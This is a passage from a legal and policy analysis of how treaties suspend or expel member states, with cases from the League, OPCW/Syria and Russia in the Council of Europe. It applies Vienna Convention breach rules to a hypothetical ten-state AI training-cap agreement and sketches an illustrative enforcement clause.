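Treaties differ in whether they allow suspension, expulsion or both. The League of Nations could expel a member but had no clause for suspending one. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, can do both. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of the law of international organisations, compares these two clauses in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Question of Expelling Recalcitrant Member States* (2022). The IAEA can only suspend, as can the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) under the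 Chemical Weapons Convention's article *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*.

| Clause | Trigger | Who decides | Effect | Path back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| League Covenant, Article 16(4) | Violation of any covenant of the League | The Council, if all the other members represented on it agree | Membership ends | None stated; the state would have to apply again |
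| Council of Europe Statute, Article 8 | Serious violation of the duty to respect human rights and the rule of law and to cooperate sincerely | The Committee of Ministers | Suspension from representation and a request to withdraw; if the state refuses, membership can end | None stated |
| IAEA Statute, Article XIX | Persistent violation of the Statute or of an agreement made under it | The General Conference by a two-thirds majority, on the Board's recommendation | Suspension of the rights and privileges of membership | None stated for violations |
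| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XII | Failure to put a problem right by a deadline that the Executive Council has set | The Conference of all parties, on the Council's recommendation | Restriction or suspension of rights and privileges | Rights return when the state takes the action needed to comply |

The wording of the trigger would matter in the ten-state case. A single run at three times the cap would be enough under the League's clause, which covered any violation. It would arguably be "serious" under the Council of Europe's clause but probably not "persistent" under the IAEA's, even though one run may be all a developer needs. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, nobody would have to judge how serious or persistent the violation was, because the test is whether the state did what the Executive Council asked in the time allowed. The home state would keep its rights if it shut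 down the run and handed over the model, but lose them if it stalled.

Missed payments are an even simpler trigger. FDD (2023), a Washington research and advocacy institute, points out that OPCW members cannot vote once their dues are two years in arrears, unless the other members decide that the cause is beyond the state's control. The IAEA has a similar rule. This penalty is easier to apply because nobody has to accuse the state of anything.

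Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's article *The Organization*, every party is a member of the OPCW and the others cannot deprive it of membership. The IAEA's Statute has no expulsion clause. This is probably because both bodies exist to check what states do with dangerous materials, and an expelled state would be harder to check. The IAEA's Board can cut off technical assistance, ask for the return of equipment and report a state to the UN Security Council. In practice it has relied on reporting states to the Council.

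Regional organisations tend to prefer suspension for a different reason. *Regional Organization Rules on Membership Suspension* (Hardt and Sasley, 2018) compares five of them. The African Union bars a government that came to power unconstitutionally from its activities, and the Organization of American States can suspend a member whose elected government has been overthrown by force. In both cases the organisation objects to the people in power and keeps the country's seat for whoever replaces them. The European Union can suspend a member's vote while its obligations remain binding. Of the five, only the Arab League's charter provides for expelling a member. The charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations refers serious breaches to a summit but does not specify what the summit may do.

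Expulsion clauses are more common where membership is a kind of endorsement. A government that belongs to the Council of Europe can present itself as a democracy that respects human rights, and the other members may reasonably want to withdraw that endorsement. The United Nations can expel a member too, although a permanent member of the Security Council could veto its own expulsion. An organisation with no expulsion clause may still have options under general treaty law.

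### The Soviet Union and the League, 1939

The Soviet Union invaded Finland on 30 November 1939, and Finland appealed to the League a few days later. A committee of the League's Assembly asked both sides to stop fighting and negotiate. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, replied that his country was not at war with Finland, because it had a friendship treaty with a Finnish government. Moscow had just set up that puppet government in a captured border town. On 14 December the Assembly condemned the invasion and the Council declared that the Soviet Union was no longer a member.

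Seven members of the Council, including Britain and France, voted for expulsion. Nobody voted against it, but several members, including China, abstained. The Covenant required the agreement of all the other members represented on the Council, so the vote left some doubt about the result. In 1945 the lawyer Leo Gross was still asking whether the Soviet Union had really been expelled.

The expulsion did not stop the war, which lasted another three months and ended with a peace treaty in which Finland ceded about a tenth of its territory. Stalin had reasons to settle, including heavy losses and possible intervention by Britain and France, but regaining the Soviet seat in the League does not seem to have been one of them. The League had also called on its members to help Finland, and some sent weapons, but they could have done so without the expulsion.

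The expulsion did little further harm to the League, which had been failing since well before December 1939. Japan, Germany and Italy had already withdrawn, and the League had not expelled Japan for invading Manchuria or Italy for invading Ethiopia. The Assembly did not meet again until 1946, when it dissolved the organisation. This is weak evidence that expulsion destroys institutions, because the League was already failing and a world war had started in September 1939. The case is better evidence that expulsion has little effect on a powerful state that has already decided to accept much greater losses to get what it wants.

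### Syria and the chemical weapons ban, 2021 to 2026

Syria joined the OPCW in 2013, under Western pressure over alleged gas attacks. Bashar al-Assad's government said it had chemical weapons at 26 locations. The OPCW has since said it has reason to believe there were 100 more, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

In April 2020, OPCW investigators found that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah on three days within a week in March 2017, using the nerve agent sarin twice and chlorine once. That July, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the attacks and whatever else it still had, and to settle the open questions about its original declaration. There were 19 open questions, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons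 Violations*. The Director-General reported in October that Syria had done none of this.

On 21 April 2021 the OPCW's Conference of all parties voted to suspend some of Syria's rights, the first time it had done this to any member. Eighty-seven states voted for the motion, 15 voted against and 34 abstained, according to the AFP count in Asharq Al-Awsat. Russia, China and Iran voted against it. The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, and got 85%. If abstentions had counted, it would have got 64% and failed.

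The OPCW decision *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Executive Council and hold office in the organisation. Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents. The decision was "without prejudice to" Syria's obligations, so it still had to declare and destroy its chemical weapons and admit inspectors. Syria would recover its rights once the Director-General reported that it had completed the measures demanded in July 2020.

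Assad's government did not become noticeably more cooperative. The last full round of consultations with the inspectors who check declarations had taken place in February 2021, two months before the vote. A UN official told the Security Council that the next round stalled because Syria repeatedly refused a visa to the inspectors' lead technical expert. The OPCW sent smaller teams instead. According to the United Nations' *Efforts Remain Unsuccessful in Organizing Consultations with Syria*, two of them visited Syria for about a week each in January and April 2023, and 20 questions remained open that September. Consultations eventually resumed. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2024) reported that the 28th round took place in September 2024, when Syria was still suspended and three months before Assad fell.

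It is unclear whether the suspension made cooperation worse, because Syria had obstructed inspectors before the vote and might have refused the visa anyway. The other members could still add pressure. In November 2023 they adopted further measures, and the OPCW secretariat was to look at ways to help states prevent transfers of chemicals, ingredients and delivery equipment that could pose a chemical weapons risk (OPCW, 2023). Controls on chip exports would play a similar role in the ten-state case.

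Syria began to cooperate with the OPCW after its government changed. It had never left the organisation, so the new authorities did not have to join. Abdulghany (2026), who writes for a Syrian human rights group that opposed Assad, notes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that the country remained the same party with the same obligations, and that what changed was the political will to cooperate. OPCW experts visited in March and April 2025 (UN Security Council, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2025), and the OPCW re-established a continuous presence that October. By May 2026 it had announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets left over from Assad's rule. In June Syria amended its declaration to add sites and munitions that the old government had hidden.

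Syria recovered its rights on 9 July 2026. The Executive Council adopted the decision by consensus, with 67 states sponsoring it, according to Taha (2026) in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. But Syria had not met the condition set in 2021. Abdulghany reports that 19 of the 26 questions raised by the secretariat were still open ten days before the decision. In November 2025, the Conference had adopted OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which let the Executive Council restore Syria's rights in view of "any progress made", even if the 2021 condition was unmet. The document also included a statement that it set no precedent.

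The members had good reason to be flexible. Syria's new government was opening its predecessor's secret sites, and it could have waited years for its vote if inspectors had to resolve every question first. However, the next state to lose its rights will probably cite the Syrian case, whether or not it is a precedent. The members would be better placed if the 2021 decision had provided for restoring some rights in return for partial compliance.

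### Russia and the Council of Europe, 2022

The Council of Europe moved much faster. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the next day the Committee of Ministers, which represents all member governments, suspended Russia from the Committee and the Parliamentary Assembly. Only Armenia joined Russia in voting against the suspension. Russia remained a member of the Council and a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, and its judge stayed on the European Court of Human Rights, according to EU Reporter's *Council of Europe suspends Russia’s rights of representation*.

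On 10 March the Committee decided to consult the Assembly about going further. Five days later, according to the Council of Europe (2022), Russia announced that it was leaving and intended to denounce the Convention. The same day, the Assembly voted 216 to none, with three abstentions, that Russia could no longer be a member. On 16 March the Committee ended Russia's membership with immediate effect, 20 days after the invasion began.

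Writing in Völkerrechtsblog, Magliveras finds several faults with this procedure. Russia had no opportunity to answer the charges, and the Statute gives an excluded member no appeal to a court. The Committee also skipped a step, since Article 8 says that it should first ask the state to withdraw and end its membership only if the state refuses. The Council of Europe secretariat's memorandum *Legal and financial consequences of the cessation of membership* (2022) describes the same two routes out, but Russia's case did not quite fit either because Russia had already given notice on its own initiative. A hearing is very unlikely to have changed the outcome, because Russian troops were openly in Ukraine. The accused state's answer could matter much more in a dispute over who controlled a hidden cluster of chips.

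By excluding Russia at once, the Committee also gave up its claim to nine months of dues. Russia's own withdrawal would have taken effect on 31 December 2022, and Russia would have owed dues until then. After the exclusion, it owed only its arrears and its dues up to 16 March. The other members apparently thought removing Russia themselves was worth more than payments they might never have received.

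Some of Russia's duties survived its expulsion. It remained a party to the Convention for another six months, and the Court can still judge complaints about what Russia did before 16 September 2022, according to the Council of Europe's *Russia ceases to be a Party to the European Convention* (2022). The Committee continues to supervise whether Russia carries out the Court's judgments. That September, 17,450 applications against Russia were pending, according to PILA's *Russia ceases to be a Party to the European Convention* (2022). But in June 2022 Russia had passed a law against enforcing any judgment that took effect after 15 March, and it has complied very little. The Court has still officially recorded violations, including in a July 2025 judgment on Russia's conduct in Ukraine since 2014. People in Russia can no longer take the government to the Court over anything it has done since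 September 2022.

The Council of Europe has done better than the League did. The other 46 members all stayed, covered Russia's share of the budget (roughly 7%), and in 2023 set up a register of the damage caused by the war. They could do this because a country such as Norway or Portugal gains from protecting human rights at home whatever Russia does. In an agreement that caps training, each member gains mainly from the others' restraint, so the Council's success does not show that nine states would keep to a cap after expelling a tenth.

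A suspended state can put pressure on the others by not meeting its continuing duties, as Russia did in an earlier dispute. The Assembly suspended the Russian delegation's vote in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea. Russia stopped attending and, from 2017, stopped paying. In 2019 the Assembly let the delegation back with its vote, although Russia still held Crimea. If the home state in the ten-state case paid a fifth of the inspectors' budget, it could try the same thing.

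### The case for keeping the breacher inside

The main argument for suspension is that inspectors keep their legal right to visit. A government can make this right almost worthless for a time, as Syria did. But a suspended state that refuses a visit still openly breaches the agreement, whereas an expelled state that does so does not. The right to visit matters a lot in a safety agreement because the nine need to know whether the run has stopped before they decide what to do about their own training.

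If a joint project offers good standing to non-members, as Forethought proposes, removing a state from the project need not end inspections there. The members could make inspections a condition of good standing, and its benefits would give the removed state a reason to accept them. A state determined to train its own frontier model would probably refuse, and the members would then know roughly as much about it as they would about a state expelled from a safety agreement.

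Suspension also preserves contact between governments, but this argument is weaker because governments can still talk to an expelled state. The United States and China, for example, have held talks on AI without belonging to any common institution. In a joint project, regular contact could be part of the problem, because engineers from the breaching state might work on shared models every day.

It is also easier for a suspended state to come back. OPCW inspectors could return to Syria within months of Assad's fall because the treaty still applied. A state that has left can sometimes return quickly too. Greece left the Council of Europe in December 1969, when the other members were about to vote on suspending its military government, and rejoined in November 1974, four months after that government fell. A four-month gap may be tolerable for a human rights organisation, but under a training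 cap it is a long time for inspectors to have no right to enter a data centre, particularly if the old government left behind a model that nobody had secured. In a joint project, the other members may also have divided up the removed state's shares and its role in the work.

### The case for removing it

Supporters of removal argue that rules have no credibility if a state can break them and remain a member. Under the earlier test, the threat of removal deters cheating if *pL*, the expected loss from removal, is greater than *G*, the gain from cheating. An expelled state loses benefits worth *B* but gains freedom from the cap, worth *F*, so *L* = *B* − *F*. If the nine instead suspend the state and withhold the same benefits, it remains bound by the cap, so *L* = *B*.

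Suppose the benefits are worth 10, freedom from the cap is worth 7, and the nine catch and punish half of all breaches. The threat of suspension then deters a state that expects to gain up to 5 by cheating. The threat of expulsion deters it only up to 1.5, because expulsion also frees the state from the cap. But if a suspended state ignores the cap, it takes the 7 anyway, and suspension deters no more than expulsion. Suspension is therefore the stronger deterrent only to the extent that the nine can enforce the remaining duties, for example by controlling chips or penalising further breaches.

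In a joint project, *B* may be large enough for removal to deter even after subtracting *F*. In an agreement that only limits training, expulsion adds little to *B*, because the nine can also withhold chips and trade from a state that is only suspended.

Protecting secrets is another reason to remove a state. Members of a safety agreement can share few secrets, since inspectors mostly need to know how much computing power a site used and for what. Some of what they share would still be sensitive, such as the layout of data centres or the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Members of a joint project share far more, possibly including model weights and training methods, and a state secretly running its own project would have a strong reason to copy them.

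The nine have to cut off access quickly in either case, and expulsion is usually too slow. If the breaching state's engineers can log in to the joint project's servers, somebody has to close their accounts within hours, before any council could meet to vote on membership. Ending membership later does not recover what the engineers copied or remember, but it does end the state's claim to future models and its part in running the project, which a state that has stolen the weights cannot reasonably expect to keep.

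The remaining objection is that a state in breach should not have a vote. Suspension meets this by removing its vote, as it did for Syria, provided the agreement also excludes the suspended state when counting majorities.

For a safety agreement, the nine should normally suspend the home state and withhold benefits. They would gain from expulsion only if membership itself gave the state something dangerous that suspension could not take away. If they expelled it because it had shut inspectors out for years, they would mostly be acknowledging that the agreement no longer restrains it. A joint project can reasonably end a state's membership sooner, as long as a separate treaty bans training outside the project and continues to bind the state. The Russian case shows the risk of relying on duties that continue after removal, because a government angry about its removal may not observe them.

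### An illustrative clause

The clause below is a plain-language illustration for the ten-state case. No draft agreement contains it, and its time limits are rough guesses about what governments could manage.

1. **Stop order.** If the inspectors give notice that a run has passed the cap, the home state has 48 hours to order the developer to stop and to preserve the model and the logs.
2. **Automatic hold.** If the home state misses that deadline, the other members stop delivering chips to it and close its access to shared models and confidential test results. The hold lasts 30 days and requires no vote.
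3. **Hearing.** Within 21 days of the notice, an independent panel shows the home state the evidence, hears its answer and publishes a finding. If the notice was wrong, the panel ends the hold at once and the other members pay compensation.
4. **Suspension.** If the panel confirms the breach and the home state has not corrected it by day 30, the other members may suspend its vote, its right to hold office and its benefits. The cap, the inspections, the reports and the dues all continue. The state may still attend meetings and speak about its own case.
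5. **Review.** Every 90 days, the chief inspector reports on which conditions the state has met.
6. **End of membership.** After 12 months of suspension, the other members may end the state's membership if it is still training above the cap or has shut out the inspectors for six of those months. Under a protocol that every state accepts on joining, the cap and the inspections bind it for another five years.
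7. **Return.** The state recovers its vote when the inspectors confirm that the run has stopped, that the developer has destroyed the model or sealed it under supervision, and that every large data centre is open to them. Chip deliveries resume in quarterly steps over the following year, as long as the inspections find nothing new. The other members may restore individual rights earlier for partial progress if they publish their reasons. A state whose membership has ended may return on the same conditions.

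If the inspectors gave notice on 1 March, the hold would begin on 3 March, the panel would hear the home state by 22 March, and the other states could suspend it from 31 March. The OPCW suspended Syria 286 days after its request to the country. In that time, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would complete about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a hundred times the cap. The clause therefore includes an automatic hold, which would keep new chips and shared secrets from the state while the panel worked, though it would not stop a run on chips the developer already had.

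The hold is also the riskiest part of the clause. Because it requires no vote, a mistaken or dishonest notice would cut off an innocent state for up to three weeks. The hearing and the compensation, neither of which Russia had in 2022, are meant to limit the damage to the home state. A state that distrusted the inspectors might still refuse to join. The drafters could offer it a deadline longer than 48 hours, but each extra week would give a developer with a cluster of that size time for another run.

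In a joint project, the hold would have to cover the home state's staff as well as its government's access. It would start as soon as notice is given, because an engineer can copy a model's weights in much less than 48 hours. The other members would freeze the state's shares and put any returns in escrow, with a neutral third party holding the money until the dispute is over. Confiscating the shares immediately would be a harsher penalty, but it would give the state less reason to return.

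The return conditions are meant to avoid the choice that members faced with Syria, between waiting for full compliance and setting aside their own rule. Restoring rights in stages rewards a new government for opening its first hidden site, but it also gives the inspectors more work. Abdulghany reports that the OPCW's Director-General put the additional needs for Syria in 2027 at about €12.3 million, so the ten states would have to agree on who pays for checking a state that wants to return.

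## What treaty law permits when the agreement has no removal clause

Suppose the ten states agreed on their cap without including a removal clause, and the home state lets its developer's run continue. The other nine would have to fall back on the general law of treaties, above all the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how states make, interpret and end treaties. Article 60, on breach, protects compliant states from having to keep honoring a treaty that another state has broken. This protection is reasonable in most treaties, but under a training cap it could release all nine states from the cap because of one violation.

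### When a breach is material

Article 60 applies only to a material breach. A state commits one if it repudiates the treaty without a legal ground, for example by announcing that the cap no longer binds it, or if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The cap is clearly essential. The duty to report any run above 10²² FLOP probably is too, since the members can't check the cap without reports, but a state that missed a report would argue that the duty is only administrative.

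This definition depends on the importance of the provision, not the size of the violation. Read literally, a run 1% over the cap is as much a material breach as a run at three times the cap. The drafters of an AI agreement could avoid disputes over small overruns by stating a margin of error. If the home state's duty was only to make reasonable efforts to stop its developer, and it did everything reasonable, it may not have violated the agreement at all. The nine would then have no material breach to act on, even though the model exists.

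The other parties could also act too early, before a breach has occurred. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build dams together on the Danube. Hungary abandoned its part of the work, Czechoslovakia began building a way to divert the river by itself, and Hungary declared the treaty at an end in May 1992. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia had not broken the treaty by building the works, but only by diverting the water in October 1992. By the same reasoning, a state that builds a large data centre has not necessarily violated a cap on training, even if the other parties suspect it plans to.

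### What the other nine may do

If the breach is material, Article 60(2) offers three responses.

| Provision | Who may act | What they may do | Effect on the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 60(2)(a) | All nine, unanimously | Suspend or terminate the treaty, in their relations with the home state or among all ten | Depends on what they choose to suspend or terminate |
| Article 60(2)(b) | A party specially affected by the breach | Suspend the treaty between itself and the home state | None in practice, because it still owes the cap to the other eight |
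| Article 60(2)(c) | Any of the nine, alone | Suspend the treaty with respect to itself, if one breach radically changes every party's position | Ends for that party while the suspension lasts |

The nine other members can come close to expelling the home state by terminating the treaty in their relations with it. They could instead suspend only the provisions on chip sales and votes. The home state has no vote on either decision, but all nine others must agree. If each were 95% likely to agree, independently of the others, they would reach unanimity about 63% of the time. In an agreement with fifty members, the other 49 would reach it about 8% of the time. Governments do not decide independently, however, and one close ally of the home state could block the other eight.

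A specially affected party can respond without anyone's agreement if it shows that the breach hurt it more than the others, which might be true of a neighbour whose banks the new model attacked. It can then stop selling chips to the home state or sharing confidential test results with it. It cannot suspend the training cap towards the home state alone, because training above the cap would also break its promise to the eight others.

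The nine have some options outside Article 60. If they never promised to sell chips, they can stop selling them. If they did promise, the law of state responsibility allows an injured state to take countermeasures, which are temporary breaches of its own duties towards the state that broke the rules. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, countermeasures must be proportionate, aim at getting the other state to comply, and be directed at that state. Because of this last requirement, they are a reasonable basis for stopping chip deliveries but a poor one for exceeding the cap.

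NATO governments separated the two kinds of duty in this way under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. Russia stopped applying the treaty in December 2007. In November 2011 the United States and its allies stopped carrying out certain duties towards Russia, such as sending it data on their forces. The United States said it would still observe the limits and perform its duties to the other parties. This lasted until November 2023, when Russia completed its withdrawal and the NATO parties suspended the whole treaty. However, most of them held far fewer weapons than the treaty allowed, so they gave up little by keeping to the limits, whereas a training cap would require its members to give up more.

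### How one breach can release everyone

Article 60(2)(c) exists because some duties cannot be suspended towards one state alone. The International Law Commission, which drafted the article, explained the problem in 1966. If one party to a disarmament treaty rearms, for example, another may need to rearm to protect itself, but it would violate its duty to all the parties that had kept the treaty. The Commission concluded that the threatened party should be free to suspend the treaty without first getting the others' consent.

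A compute cap fits that description well, because a rival that trains a much stronger model may change the position of every other member. Each of the nine could therefore claim a right to suspend the cap for itself without persuading the other eight. The text also does not limit the response to the size of the breach, so a state could answer a run at three times the cap with one at a hundred times. A government that already regretted signing could use another member's breach as an excuse to suspend the cap.

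If all nine did this, ten states could be training above the cap, and only the home state would have broken the law. The default rule would then have allowed training above the cap to spread when the members needed to confine it to one state. Whether the nine would use the right depends on what each expects to gain from continued restraint, but the law would not stop them.

Article 60(2)(c) refers to the character of the treaty and the general effect of a material breach, which weakens the case for a narrower reading. A court might still ask about the particular breach, though. A training run by a minor AI power might change very little for the United States or China, and they could then hardly claim that their position had radically changed. Suspension is also meant to be temporary, and Article 72 requires states not to obstruct the treaty's return to operation in the meantime. But a state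 that resumes compliance after six months keeps any model it trained during that time.

### What a replacement must say

The parties can avoid the default rules on breach by writing their own into the agreement. Article 60(4) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes those defaults "without prejudice" to any provision in the treaty that applies in the event of a breach.

A removal clause alone may not be enough. The illustrative clause for the ten states deals with the state in breach and does not mention the duties of the other nine. One of them could argue that the clause adds to Article 60 without replacing it, and suspend the cap for itself while the panel was still hearing the case. The agreement needs an explicit sentence, for example:

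> A breach of the cap by one party does not release any other party from the cap. For such a breach, the responses in this agreement replace those in Article 60(2) of the Vienna Convention and any similar rule of customary law.

European Union members already live under such a rule. In a 1979 case about French restrictions on British lamb, the Court of Justice held that a member may not take measures on its own authority to make up for another member's breach. The EU can require this because the European Commission can take the offender to a court whose judgments are binding. Rival AI powers are unlikely to accept a court with that much authority, so their rule would be weaker.

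The automatic hold in the illustrative clause gives the nine an alternative to suspending the cap. The replacement should also specify which duties the nine still owe the home state during the hold, such as protecting information that state has already handed over.

A harder choice is whether the nine may ever relax the cap themselves. A government that believes a rival is about to gain a decisive lead will probably leave the agreement or cheat if the rules give it no other option. After a finding of breach, the replacement could let the nine vote by a large majority to raise the cap together, to a stated level and for no more than six months. All nine would then still share one limit and one set of inspectors, which they would lose if they suspended the agreement separately. An agreement like MIRI's would have little use for this provision, because its premise is that training above the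 cap could be catastrophic no matter who does it. Its drafters could reasonably leave the provision out and accept that some members might withdraw.

A state that has given up Article 60(2)(c) may try Article 62, which allows a party to end or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must radically transform the duties they still have to perform. A detailed chapter on breach would make it difficult to argue that a breach was such a change, because the chapter shows that the parties foresaw one.

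### Notice, objections and falling membership

A state that relies on Article 60 must also follow the procedure in Article 65. It must notify the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why, then wait at least three months unless there is "special urgency". If no party objects, it may go ahead. If any party does, they must all seek a solution through negotiation, mediation, arbitration or other peaceful means. If they have found none after twelve months, any of them can request conciliation under Article 66, which produces recommendations that the parties may reject.

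In the ten-state case, if the United Kingdom gave notice on 1 March that it would suspend chip sales to the home state under Article 60(2)(b), it could not suspend them before 1 June. By then the developer's 10,000 H100s could have completed another 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about forty times the cap. The home state would certainly object, and conciliation might not start until the following spring. The United Kingdom could claim special urgency to act sooner, but the Convention does not define the term, and a state that acts early on a mistaken claim may itself be in breach.

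The same delay could help when a member wants to suspend the cap for itself, since the others would have three months to dissuade it. Article 65(5) weakens this protection because it allows a state that gave no notice to give it later, in answer to an accusation that it is not performing the treaty. A member could secretly start a large run and invoke the home state's breach only after inspectors found the run.

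An AI agreement can set its own timetable, as the illustrative clause does. The drafters should also say whether a member may act before the hearing and which facts make a case urgent, such as a training run that will pass the cap within days.

Under Article 55, a multilateral treaty does not terminate merely because it has fewer parties than it needed to enter into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. If the ten states had required eight ratifications and four members later left, the remaining six would still have a treaty. This protects them from a state that hopes to end the agreement by leaving. It also means that an agreement can stay legally in force but have little practical effect because its remaining members own few chips.

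Some treaties set a minimum number of parties. The Genocide Convention would cease to be in force if denunciations left it with fewer than sixteen. For a training cap, the number of parties matters less than their share of the world's AI computing power. The drafters could require a review conference if members with, say, 30% of that computing power left or lost their membership. Automatic termination would be worse, because a state with 30% could then end the agreement for everyone by leaving.

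### Which AI states the Convention binds

The Convention entered into force in 1980 and has 119 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. They include the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Canada. China, which joined in 1997, and Russia are also parties, but both rejected the settlement procedures in Article 66. The United States signed in 1970 but has never ratified, and France and India have not joined. Of the nine founders that Forethought proposes for its joint AI project, only the United States is outside the Convention.

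These states are still bound by customary international law, the rules that states generally observe because they believe the law requires it. The International Court of Justice has said more than once that the rules on ending a treaty for breach reflect custom in many respects, and the US State Department has long accepted that much of the Convention does too. The United States and China would therefore have broadly the same rights under Article 60, including the troublesome one in Article 60(2)(c).

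The procedure is less certain. In the Danube case, where Hungary had given six days' notice, the International Court of Justice said that Articles 65 to 67 generally reflect customary law and rest on a duty to act in good faith. But in *Racke* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that the specific requirements of Article 65 are not custom. That case concerned whether the European Community could suspend trade concessions to Yugoslavia during the war there without waiting the three months set by Article 65. Washington could rely on *Racke* to act against China within days, while China would cite the three-month period. The ten states could avoid having to settle this argument during a crisis by putting a timetable in the agreement.

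### Whether silence leaves a power to expel

If the ten-state agreement creates an organisation with a council and a secretariat, Article 5 of the Vienna Convention makes the Convention apply without prejudice to the organisation's own rules. A suspension clause or a settled practice of the council would therefore take priority over Article 60. If the rules don't address expulsion, lawyers disagree about whether the organisation has an unwritten power to expel. The answer matters most when the other nine states are not unanimous, because Article 60(2)(a) already lets them act if they are. If one held out, the other eight would need another legal basis.

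On the traditional view, members cannot expel a state if the treaty has no expulsion clause. A state joins on the treaty's terms, and the other members cannot later add a new way to lose membership. Drafters have also included expulsion clauses when they wanted them, as in the League of Nations Covenant and the UN Charter. If they provided only for suspension, they presumably did not intend to allow expulsion.

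This argument became urgent during Greece's debt crisis. The EU treaties let a member leave the Union and let the other members suspend some of its rights, but they give no power to expel it from the Union or the eurozone. In July 2015 the German finance ministry suggested that Greece might take a "time-out" from the euro for at least five years. Phoebus Athanassiou had already concluded, in a 2009 legal paper for the European Central Bank, that the chance of an expulsion was close to zero.

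Joseph Blocher, Mitu Gulati and Laurence Helfer disputed this view in *Can Greece Be Expelled from the Eurozone?* (2016). They argued that a treaty that does not mention expulsion leaves a gap rather than a prohibition, and that lawyers have to work out which default rule should fill it. A complete ban would let a state break every important rule and keep its vote, while an unlimited power to expel would let the stronger members threaten the weaker ones. A rule between the two could allow expulsion only after serious and continuing breaches, with warnings and a hearing.

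The International Court of Justice's 1971 opinion on Namibia gives some support to the view that parties can expel a member for serious breach when the treaty has no removal clause. The UN General Assembly had ended South Africa's mandate to govern the territory, although the mandate had no clause for ending it. The Court upheld the decision, reasoning that a treaty's silence does not exclude a right that comes from general international law, such as the right to end a treaty for serious breach. But South Africa lost a mandate, not its membership of an organisation, so the opinion does not settle whether a member can be expelled.

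Governments have sometimes excluded a member before settling whether they had the legal power to do so. In January 1962 the Organization of American States excluded Cuba's government from taking part, although its Charter then had no clause on suspension or expulsion. Fourteen governments voted in favour, Cuba voted against, and six abstained, including Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. Several of the six doubted that the organisation had the power. Despite its weak legal basis, the exclusion lasted until 2009. But Cuba was a small country facing a bloc led by the United States, and excluding a leading AI power would be much harder to sustain.

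For an AI agreement, it would be unwise to rely on an implied power to expel. An expelled state could insist it was still a member, claim its chip deliveries and refuse to recognise anything the council decided without it. A smaller state thinking of joining would have to wonder whether a majority could later remove it on unwritten grounds. The drafters can address both problems with one sentence that either grants the power and sets its conditions or rules out expulsion.

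### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a useful test because it is a real treaty with almost no provision for removing a party, though it is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the European Union had ratified, on 15 May. China has not signed. The official text (Council of Europe, 2024) requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council member states. If four more signatories, including three member states, ratified on 15 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

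Until then, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires signatories only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains. A signatory can end that duty by making clear that it does not intend to ratify.

The ten-state breach would probably fall outside the convention. The Council of Europe states that the convention does not apply to national defence, or to research and development unless testing may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions, including those for most private-sector activity, to make the convention less effective. A fairer test is a breach the convention was written to cover. Suppose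 it is in force and one party's police use face recognition to find and jail people who attended peaceful protests.

A majority of the other parties could call a meeting of the Conference of the Parties, in which every party has a seat. The Conference can make specific recommendations on how to apply the convention and help to settle disputes, but Portfolio notes that it is not a court and cannot impose sanctions. Article 29 directs the parties to settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, with no deadline and no compulsory arbitration. Victims could go to the European Court of Human Rights if the offender is also a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, but the United States and Japan are not.

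The closest thing to a removal clause in the AI convention is Article 23(8). It lets the Conference restrict a party's participation in its work if the Council of Europe has already ended that party's membership for seriously violating the Council's Statute. A similar rule applies to a non-member, such as Canada, if the Committee of Ministers ends relations with it on similar grounds. Violating the AI convention does not itself trigger either rule, and a restricted state would remain a party with continuing duties.

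Article 60 of the Vienna Convention would add little. Many duties in the AI convention are loosely worded (parties must adopt measures that "seek to ensure" some result), so the other parties might struggle to prove a violation. Jailing protesters should be serious enough to count as a material breach. But Article 60(5) excludes provisions that protect people in treaties of a humanitarian character, and most lawyers extend this to human rights treaties, so the other parties could not respond by dropping the protections they owe to people at home. Article 60(2)(c) would fit poorly in any case, because human rights duties, unlike a training cap, do not depend on the other parties' restraint.

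The other parties could still agree unanimously to suspend the provisions on cooperation, for instance by no longer exchanging information on AI risks with the offender. Losing that information would be a small penalty for a government willing to jail protesters. The EU's participation complicates suspension slightly, because the Vienna Convention covers treaties between states. A separate 1986 convention, with a nearly identical Article 60, was written for treaties that include organisations.

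The parties could not easily add a stronger clause after the breach, because under Article 28 an amendment enters into force only when every party has accepted it, including the party in breach. The Conference will have to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force. Those rules could set out how it hears a complaint against a party and publishes its findings, provided the parties agree on the rules before any party faces a complaint.

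## Finding a breach and voting against a member that can block

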